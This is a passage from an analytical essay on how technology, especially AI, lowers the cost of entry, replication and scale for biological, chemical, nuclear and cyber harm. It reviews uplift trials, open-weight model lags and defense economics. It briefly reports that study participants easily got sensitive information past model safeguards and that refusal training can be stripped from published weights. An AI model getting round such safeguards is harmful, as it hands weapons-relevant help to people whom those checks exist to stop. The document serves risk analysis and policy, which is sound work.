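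This thought experiment is a good test of the criterion because it changes only the cost of entry. The hypothetical bomb is as destructive as a real one, and the people are the same. That one change turns a weapon that nine states have into one that could end civilization.

One objection is that the apocalyptic residual may be smaller than Bostrom assumes. Common objects already allow a person to kill dozens of strangers, and very few people use them that way. Bioterrorism has also been very rare, but that could be because few people are willing or because few are able, and the record of attacks isn't enough to tell which. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* attributes the rarity mostly to technological limits, and expects that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means.

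Schneier's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* gives a reason to expect the residual to grow as entry gets easier. Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, yet murderous doctors are rare. He thinks this is because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also teaches them a moral code. If so, the good behavior of today's experts is weak evidence of how untrained people would behave with the same abilities.

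Another objection is that the thought experiment assumes its first premise, that entry is easy, and so provides no evidence that entry will be easy for any real technology. People have long predicted that biology would become easy. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 review, quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. The review lists the danger from do-it-yourself biology among the "myths" of the field.

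Critics also object that Bostrom's remedies, which include much more intrusive policing and stronger global governance, could give a government enough power to become a tyranny. This may be a good reason to reject the remedies, but it doesn't affect how hard the weapon is to build.

### Aum Shinrikyo had money but not skill

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement founded in the 1980s by Shoko Asahara, who taught that the world was about to end. It had thousands of members, including science graduates from good universities. Its network of businesses made it very rich for a terrorist group, and its legal status as a religion made the police slow to investigate, which gave it unusual time and protection from discovery.

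Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make biological weapons and failed. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, its members didn't understand the agents well enough to know that those agents wouldn't do what the group wanted. Its chemical weapons worked to some extent. In March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, though the gas was too poor in quality to kill on the scale the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, intended.

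Organization was part of the problem. A book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, reviewed on Eukaryote Writes Blog, compares Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological weapons programs. All of them spent heavily and got little of military use. She argues that because tacit knowledge is in people's heads, a program depends on specialists working closely together and learning from each other's mistakes. Secrecy prevents this, and it also forces leaders to trust their subordinates' reports, since few outsiders can check the results.

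The components therefore work against each other. An actor that keeps its teams small and separate is less likely to be caught, but skill spreads more slowly between them. Hiring more experts brings in the skill but makes a leak more likely.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* claims that Aum's weapons would have been many orders of magnitude more lethal with technical help. This is possible but goes beyond the evidence. With better advice, members might have learned that their material was useless, but someone would still have had to ask the right question, accept the answer and report it to a leader who believed himself divine. However, a group that gets its advice from software needs fewer specialists, so fewer people could inform the police.

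### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

People with a hobbyist's resources far outnumber groups with the resources of Aum, which in turn far outnumber states. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models which of these actors is most likely to cause a biological attack or accident. It treats a release as the result of a chain of steps, and an actor must succeed at every one.

The model assumes that actors' power, meaning their overall resources and ability, follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. It also assumes that an actor's chance of succeeding at a step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for actors much too weak for the step, rises steeply around the power the step requires, and flattens out near certainty for the strongest.

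A simplified example with two kinds of actor shows what follows. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors with a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong actors with a 90 percent chance. If N actors each have a chance p at each of n independent steps, then

expected successes = N × pⁿ

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
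| 1 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |

With five steps, almost all the danger comes from the strong actors, even though there are a thousand times as many weak ones. Removing two steps reverses this. Sandberg and Nelson find more generally that if an event happens, a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

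They also find that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one limits actors most. The effect of a technology that makes some steps easier therefore depends on how hard the remaining steps are, as two versions of the five-step chain show. In the first, weak actors have a 10 percent chance at every step, and a new tool raises four of the five to 90 percent. Their expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 656. In the second, they already have a 90 percent chance at four steps but only a 1 in 100,000 chance at the fifth. A tool that makes the four easy steps certain raises their expected number of successes only from 0.07 to 0.1.

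The model leaves out two things that would make weak actors more dangerous than the table suggests. The steps aren't really independent, because somebody who is good at one kind of laboratory work is probably good at others, so a disgruntled researcher with few resources may still do most of the steps well. Actors can often retry a failed step, if they have time and nobody notices. The table also assumes that all the actors are trying, but a powerful state may not, because it usually has a lot to lose.

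Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that making an agent that spreads by itself is much harder than any other step. He considers only agents that could cause a global catastrophe, which he says must be able to spread this way and be new to the defenders. Whether an agent spreads depends mostly on the people and places around it and only slightly on its design, so nobody, however intelligent, can calculate this from the design in advance. A developer would have to test it, slowly and expensively, in something close to the real world. Montague concludes that only a well-resourced group acting deliberately could succeed, and that governments should look for the large traces such a program leaves instead of restricting access for everybody who works in biology.

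Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to the large class of weak actors. But their abstract says nearly the opposite about long chains. They actually disagree about whether better technology can make the chain short enough for weak actors to matter. Montague thinks it can't, since neither biotechnology nor AI makes the hard step easier.

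Montague's case depends on how hard that step is. He puts it at tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier steps, but doesn't derive these figures from data. If "harder" means less likely to succeed, the range is too wide to settle the question. For example, if 10,000 weak actors each have a 90 percent chance at each of four ordinary steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.6 if the fifth step is 10,000 times harder and 0.0006 if it is ten million times harder. The argument also doesn't cover an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people without spreading across the world. For known diseases, Montague relies on defenders' existing knowledge and vaccines, so his argument also depends on their ability to deliver those vaccines.

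Nelson herself has since warned against concentrating on weak actors. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, say that work on AI and biology is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and organized terrorist groups.

### What AI adds on paper

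*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI will do most to spread weapons whose main obstacle is expertise, such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and least to spread those whose main obstacle is materials. If so, AI should help untrained people a lot in biology and very little with nuclear weapons. Since 2025, several groups have tested parts of this by giving novices a task and measuring the difference between those who have AI and those who don't, which researchers call "uplift."

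AI helps novices a lot when the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, and they worked for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models of 2025. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

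The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Ten of the 57 participants gave most of the answers, each alternating between working with and without AI. Everybody knew which condition they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried.

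The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found an effect of similar size. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent of the AI group had.

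Results are less consistent for plans of whole attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which 527 people with little or no relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

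An improvement counted as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the standard in any domain.

The nuclear result fits the argument that AI can't replace materials, but the other results don't fit it well. Biology is supposed to be the field where expertise matters most, whereas a radiological weapon needs radioactive material that governments control. The likely reason is that the experts graded written plans that nobody carried out, and a plan can describe how to obtain a controlled material without its author obtaining any. The nuclear scenario also involved smuggling existing material across a border on a budget of $75,000, so it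 left out the cost of enrichment, which is supposed to make nuclear weapons different.

Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a smaller trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, another AI model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial measured how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3, so a small difference could mean that both models help a lot or that neither does. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

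### What AI adds in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are much rarer because they are slow and expensive. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. They attempted a standard exercise with bacteria, using either an AI model or only the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, as one would expect with so few people.

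*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves a series of tasks resembling the production of a virus, using harmless materials. They got safety training and a list of supplies, but no instructions.

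The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. This difference just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner.

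Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore do anything from lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them, but a fourfold gain like the one on computer tasks is unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect."

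Even that result needs care, because far fewer participants finished than the trial's designers had expected. They had predicted 19 percent in the internet group and 40 percent in the AI group. At the lower rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. The respondents' forecasts were also too high, at 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

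The trial measured little besides skill, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials, hide their work or combine the steps into one project. A first working capability requires all of these, and AI might help with some but not others.

### Why novices gained so little

The gap between computer and laboratory results surprised people because the models scored so well on tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that an untrained person in biology often lacks skill rather than knowledge, and a chatbot can't do the physical work. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful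 than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand techniques better than text does.

But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Growing cells is the task that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. AI also helped most with this task. It helped least with assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right pieces and supplies. That choice requires explicit knowledge, which the models often got wrong.

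Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave bad advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, including in a case where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial underestimates what a novice could do today, but better advice will make less difference if the main obstacle was manual skill. Further laboratory trials could help to settle which it was, and Reflection is in the early stages of running some.

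There are already hints that newer results may differ. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Their judgment draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and the novices' success at growing cells partly supports it. But only nine of 153 people completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had all the supplies they needed. Learning one basic skill is evidently much easier than learning several and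 performing them all correctly.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews these and other studies and concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks. It warns against comparing effect sizes across studies that measure different things. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. In the risk-chain model, these people sit between the hobbyist and the state. There are fewer of them than novices, but they start with a better chance at every step. A trial of novices could therefore show little uplift while the danger from this group grows.

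Computer attacks avoid most of these difficulties because they require no laboratory or controlled materials. Schneier traces how the skill needed has fallen since 1998, when members of the hacker group L0pht, who had years of expertise, told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. "Script kiddies," who ran programs written by others, needed very little expertise, and AI systems can now carry out attacks with minimal instructions, though skilled attackers still get more out of them. For simpler attacks, expertise was the main barrier to entry, and attackers can now get much of it from software that keeps getting cheaper.

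## Cost of replication: what each further copy requires

The cost of replication, the price of each further copy or use once the first exists, is what economists call a marginal cost. The cost of entry is a fixed cost, because an actor pays it once no matter how often it then uses the capability. Together they determine what each use costs on average:

average cost per use = fixed cost / number of uses + marginal cost

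Suppose that a warhead and an AI model that can attack computer networks each cost $100 million to develop, and that each warhead costs another $10 million to build. Each attack attempt by the model would cost $1.19, the price that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates for one long run by DeepSeek V4-Pro on a simulated network.

| Number of uses | Average cost per warhead | Average cost per attack attempt |
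|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 million | $100 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 10,000 | $10.01 million | $10,001 |
| 1 million | $10.0001 million | $101 |

A warhead never costs less than $10 million, while the average cost of an attempt keeps falling toward $1.19. An actor with $200 million could build ten warheads or make 84 million attempts. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the running cost per success is $119. Bulk fraud and spam are profitable because each attempt costs so little that most can fail. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its results don't show how often an attempt would succeed against a real company.

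Cheap replication can also remove the cost of entry, the $100 million in the formula, for everyone except the original developer. Someone who steals the file containing an AI model can run as many copies as their computers allow, whereas stealing a warhead yields only one. If the developer publishes the file, others can run the model without stealing it.

### Manufacture, digital copying and self-replication

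Each additional nuclear warhead must be manufactured with its own fissile material, so a state that has built one bomb must enrich more uranium or make more plutonium for the next. Larger plants and experienced workers lower the price of each warhead, but they don't remove the need for material.

Copying malware costs almost nothing, and the thousandth copy works as well as the first. The main limit is the number of machines that have the flaw it exploits. But using a copy can reveal the malware, and once a victim has found it and shared a description, all the other copies lose some of their value. Each further successful attack may therefore cost more, even though copying the malware is no more expensive.

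Trained AI models are also files, but running one takes computing power, so chips limit how many copies can work at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

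Contagious pathogens and computer worms copy themselves using their victims' cells or machines, so the attacker only has to cause the first infection. If each case infects R others, the nth generation has Rⁿ new cases. With R = 2, the twentieth generation has more than a million. A shortage of hosts stops this growth. When only a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, each case infects R × s others, and the outbreak shrinks once s falls below 1/R. That happens when more than half the population is immune if R = 2, or more than three quarters if R = 4.

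The Slammer worm of January 2003 came close to the limits of this kind of copying. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Growth slowed within minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the network, but after ten minutes it had infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines.

Self-replicating malware makes further copies without further work by the attacker, but the attacker gives up control over where it spreads. Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. An attacker who cares where the damage occurs has a reason to avoid self-replication, but this doesn't restrain someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible.

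### Why a release can't be undone

In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended. He and a friend arranged for an anonymous message telling administrators how to stop it, but the worm had already clogged the network, and the message got through too late to help.

Recalling something that people can copy requires finding every copy, because any one that remains can be used to replace the rest. If 1,000 people have a file and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Destroying half of the copies therefore accomplishes nothing, unlike destroying half of a country's warheads, which leaves it with half as many.

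A company can still withdraw an AI model if it keeps the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license before letting any foreign person use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

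The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. After that, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards that remain, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) conclude in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that publishing an advanced model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly.

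A permanent release can become less dangerous over time. Malware stops working on machines whose owners have fixed the flaw it exploits, and an old AI model may be of little use against defenders who have a much better one. Even a self-replicating agent can disappear if it runs out of hosts, as smallpox did in the 1970s, but that took a worldwide vaccination campaign. Governments can also control other things an attacker needs. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they target the right chokepoints.

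### The falling price of an earlier AI capability

Even if no developer published its weights, AI capabilities would spread, because matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing power for training, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. The *access effect* is that reaching a given performance takes less money over time, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys more performance.

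They cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years and that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the training cost fell about 3.6-fold a year. This is consistent with one of their examples, in which the cost of training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard set of images fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 3.8-fold a year.

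The performance effect explains why the leaders can stay ahead even while others catch up with their old models. A company that spends heavily on training reaches a dangerous capability first. As the cost of reaching that capability falls, a smaller company and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large company has a better model. The leaders are also spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models is rising 3.5-fold a year.

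How much the lead matters depends on the task. If an attack requires a certain level of skill, an attacker whose model reaches that level gains little from a better model. The leader's extra performance protects people only if defenders can use it to improve their defenses.

The access effect lowers the cost of training, which is part of the cost of entry. The cost of replication for AI is the cost of running a model, and this has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later,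 GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

The 13-fold figure averages very different rates. The cost of reaching a score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Costs also fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

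*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and the earlier studies it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at 5-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years. At 13-fold, it would cost about $6. But these are prices for answering test questions. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts, for checking the results and for the computers used in the attack, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall at the same rate.

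### How soon anyone can download it

A model that is cheap to run is of limited use to an attacker if the developer monitors every request. The lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones therefore shows how long defenders have before attackers can use a capability without monitoring.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on December 3, 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

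AISI measured the lag for cyberattacks specifically by giving models 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. One of the longer attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks at its release, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models.

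| Measured by | Capability | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap in cyber capability was narrowing. Barry's later figure doesn't show that the gap kept narrowing, although the two used different tests. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

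The open models were cheaper as well. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices.

All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, but the developer may already have had the capability for some time. Defenders who work with the developer may therefore have longer to prepare. Many attackers also have to wait longer, since the largest open models need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

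### Copying defenses

Defenders benefit from cheap copying too. If a rule that detects a piece of malware costs $100,000 to write, and a security company sends it to ten million machines, the cost is one cent per machine. Software patches are also cheap to copy, although owners often delay installing them.

How much a copied defense helps depends partly on whether attackers are copying too. One rule can stop the same malware on millions of machines, but it does little against an attack designed for a single bank. Clem Delangue, who heads the open-weight model host Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

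Their disagreement is largely about speed. Suppose attackers switch to a new method every A days, and defenders need D days to find a countermeasure and copy it to everyone. If D is less than A, attackers have a working method D/A of the time. If a gang changes its method every week, people are exposed 14 percent of the time when defenders respond in a day, and all the time when they take a week or more. Easy copying shortens the time defenders spend distributing a countermeasure, but not the time they need to discover the attack and work out how to stop it.

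This calculation assumes that attackers can change methods without effort or risk. Luo (2026) built both adaptive malware and a system for detecting it, and argues in *Whetstones* that adapting is very hard for attackers. Defenders can train a detector on stored data, while attackers have to try things on live systems and risk exposure each time. A new version of the detector makes much of what they learned obsolete, so frequent updates can help even if each one is only slightly better. This advantage is smaller if attackers can buy the same security product and test their malware on it in private, which they have more reason to do when millions of people use it.

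A copied defense must also work on machines other than the one it was made for. Copying a detection rule is free, but adjusting it to each workplace takes labor. An early version of Luo's detector, trained on a single machine, raised false alarms on 92 percent of normal events on other machines. Training on several machines reduced this to an average of 3.4 percent, which is still 34,000 false alarms per million normal events. A detector trained on web servers wrongly flagged 19 percent of normal events on software developers' machines. False alarms also became more common as normal activity changed.

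A faulty update is as easy to copy as a working one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Testing an update on a few machines first reduces this risk but slows the response.

Defenders have rarely used self-replication, although it would solve the problem of distributing fixes. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. It overloaded many networks as it searched for machines to fix. Unlike attackers, defenders generally need the owner's permission.

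Easy copying helps defenders most if they get a new AI capability first and have enough computing power to use it widely. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Since each running copy needs chips, these developers could run far more copies than a criminal gang, though their advantage is smaller against a wealthy state. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that the advantage extends to biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

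Vaccines are another difficulty for defenders in biology, who can copy a vaccine's design almost for free but must manufacture every dose. In January 2020 Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The public didn't begin to receive it until December, after months of trials and manufacturing during which the virus kept copying itself.

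## Scale of output: one large harm or very many small ones

Scale of output, the harm one actor can cause, can come from one large event or from many small ones. A simple identity separates the two routes:

expected harm = capable actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

The cost of entry largely determines the first term, and the cost of replication limits the second. Two invented cases show how differently the same total can arise:

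| | Capable actors | Attempts per actor, per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic event | 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Mass misuse | 10,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 billion |

Expected harm depends mainly on the harm per success for the catastrophe and on the number of attempts for mass misuse. In this example, mass misuse succeeds ten million times a year, so the annual total hardly varies and defenders can quickly see whether a new filter works. Cutting the yearly chance of the catastrophe from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent would be worth $9 billion a year, but almost nobody could tell from the record that the measure had worked. Expected harm also counts a single trillion-dollar disaster the same as a billion thousand-dollar thefts, although a society might recover only from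 the thefts.

The identity can give the wrong total if its terms are averages over very unequal actors. Suppose 99 amateurs each make 100 attempts with a 0.1 percent chance of success, while one professional makes a million attempts with a 1 percent chance. Together they succeed about 10,000 times, and the professional accounts for nearly all of those successes. Multiplying the number of actors by the average number of attempts per actor and the chance of success averaged across actors gives only about 1,100.

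### The biological weapon that costs $1

People often compare catastrophic weapons by harm per dollar. In the best-known comparison, causing civilian casualties over one square kilometer costs $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Writers usually credit these figures to the United Nations in 1969. Jewish Virtual Library's *Terrorism* quotes them from a 1987 book by Joseph Douglass and Neil Livingstone, who attribute them to experts "appearing before a UN panel," which makes them testimony to the panel rather than its findings.

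The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) compares what a single strategic bomber could do to an unprotected population with a one-megaton nuclear bomb, 15 tons of nerve agent or 10 tons of a biological agent. It also estimates what a country would have to invest over several years to develop and produce each type of weapon. The last column below divides that investment by the area affected.

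| Weapon | Often-repeated cost per km² | Area one bomber could affect | Investment in the program | Investment per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $800 | Up to 300 km² | $5–10 billion | $17–33 million |
| Nerve agent | $600 | Up to 60 km² | $1–5 billion | $17–83 million |
| Biological | $1 | Up to 100,000 km² | $1–5 billion | $10,000–50,000 |

Biological weapons are still hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than nuclear ones, but every figure is at least ten thousand times higher than the one people repeat. Nerve agents are no longer cheaper than nuclear weapons. The last column overstates the cost of a long campaign because it assigns the cost of the whole program to a single flight. The panel also notes that a country could make individual weapons without investing so much. The figure of $1 per square kilometer is too low. At that price, an attack on 100,000 square kilometers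 would cost $100,000, which can't include the program and would hardly pay for the aircraft.

The area is doubtful too, because the panel says that the agent loses its infectivity in the air and might deliver an effective dose to much less than 100,000 square kilometers. In the panel's worked example, half of the unprotected people would be infected over about 5,000 square kilometers. Using that area would by itself raise the cost per square kilometer twentyfold.

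Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) instead ranks the nuclear weapon above the biological one. It estimates that 100 kilograms of anthrax would affect 140 square kilometers and kill up to 1.4 million people, while a one-megaton hydrogen bomb would affect 190 square kilometers and kill up to 1.9 million. The UN assumed a biological payload 100 times larger, which explains much of the difference, but its estimate of the area affected per ton is still about seven times larger.

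The harm within an affected square kilometer also differs by weapon. The UN panel assumed that the nuclear bomb would kill 90 percent of people and the nerve agent 50 percent, while the biological agent would make half ill and kill a quarter if nobody got medical treatment. Only the bomb would destroy buildings. The harm from each successful attack also depends on the defense. In the panel's example of a nerve gas attack on a town of 80,000, a surprise attack kills about 20,000 people. With ideal warning and shelters, perhaps no more than 2,000 would die, but the panel thought no town would ever have such protection.

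The panel called such comparisons "a hazardous and often futile exercise," since an army cares whether a weapon achieves a particular objective. It concluded that chemical and biological weapons were no cheap substitute for other arms. A country that acquired them would still need conventional forces. New Zealand Press Association's *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind* reported that conclusion the same week, but people have kept repeating the $1 figure for longer.

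The most serious omission is the chance of success. *Avoiding the Plague* (Sherman, 2007) cites a government estimate that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, but also reports that bioterrorism had killed only about half a dozen people worldwide. Aum Shinrikyo reportedly made at least nine failed attempts to use biological agents between 1990 and 1993.

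Those failures don't show that the risk is negligible. If the nine attempts were independent, they would be consistent with a chance of success as high as 28 percent. But the group repeated some of its mistakes, so the attempts weren't independent and are even weaker evidence about a more competent group. An attack that would kill a million people if it worked could therefore have an expected toll from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands. Harm per dollar leaves out this uncertainty because it counts the harm as if the attack were certain to work.

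### How one sale in twelve million emails can pay

Mass misuse is much easier to measure because it happens all the time. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for an online pharmacy, to measure how often spam leads to a sale. They altered some messages to link to their own copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy showed an error when a visitor tried to pay, so a "sale" in their data is an attempted purchase.

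| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million |
| Emails accepted by mail servers | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

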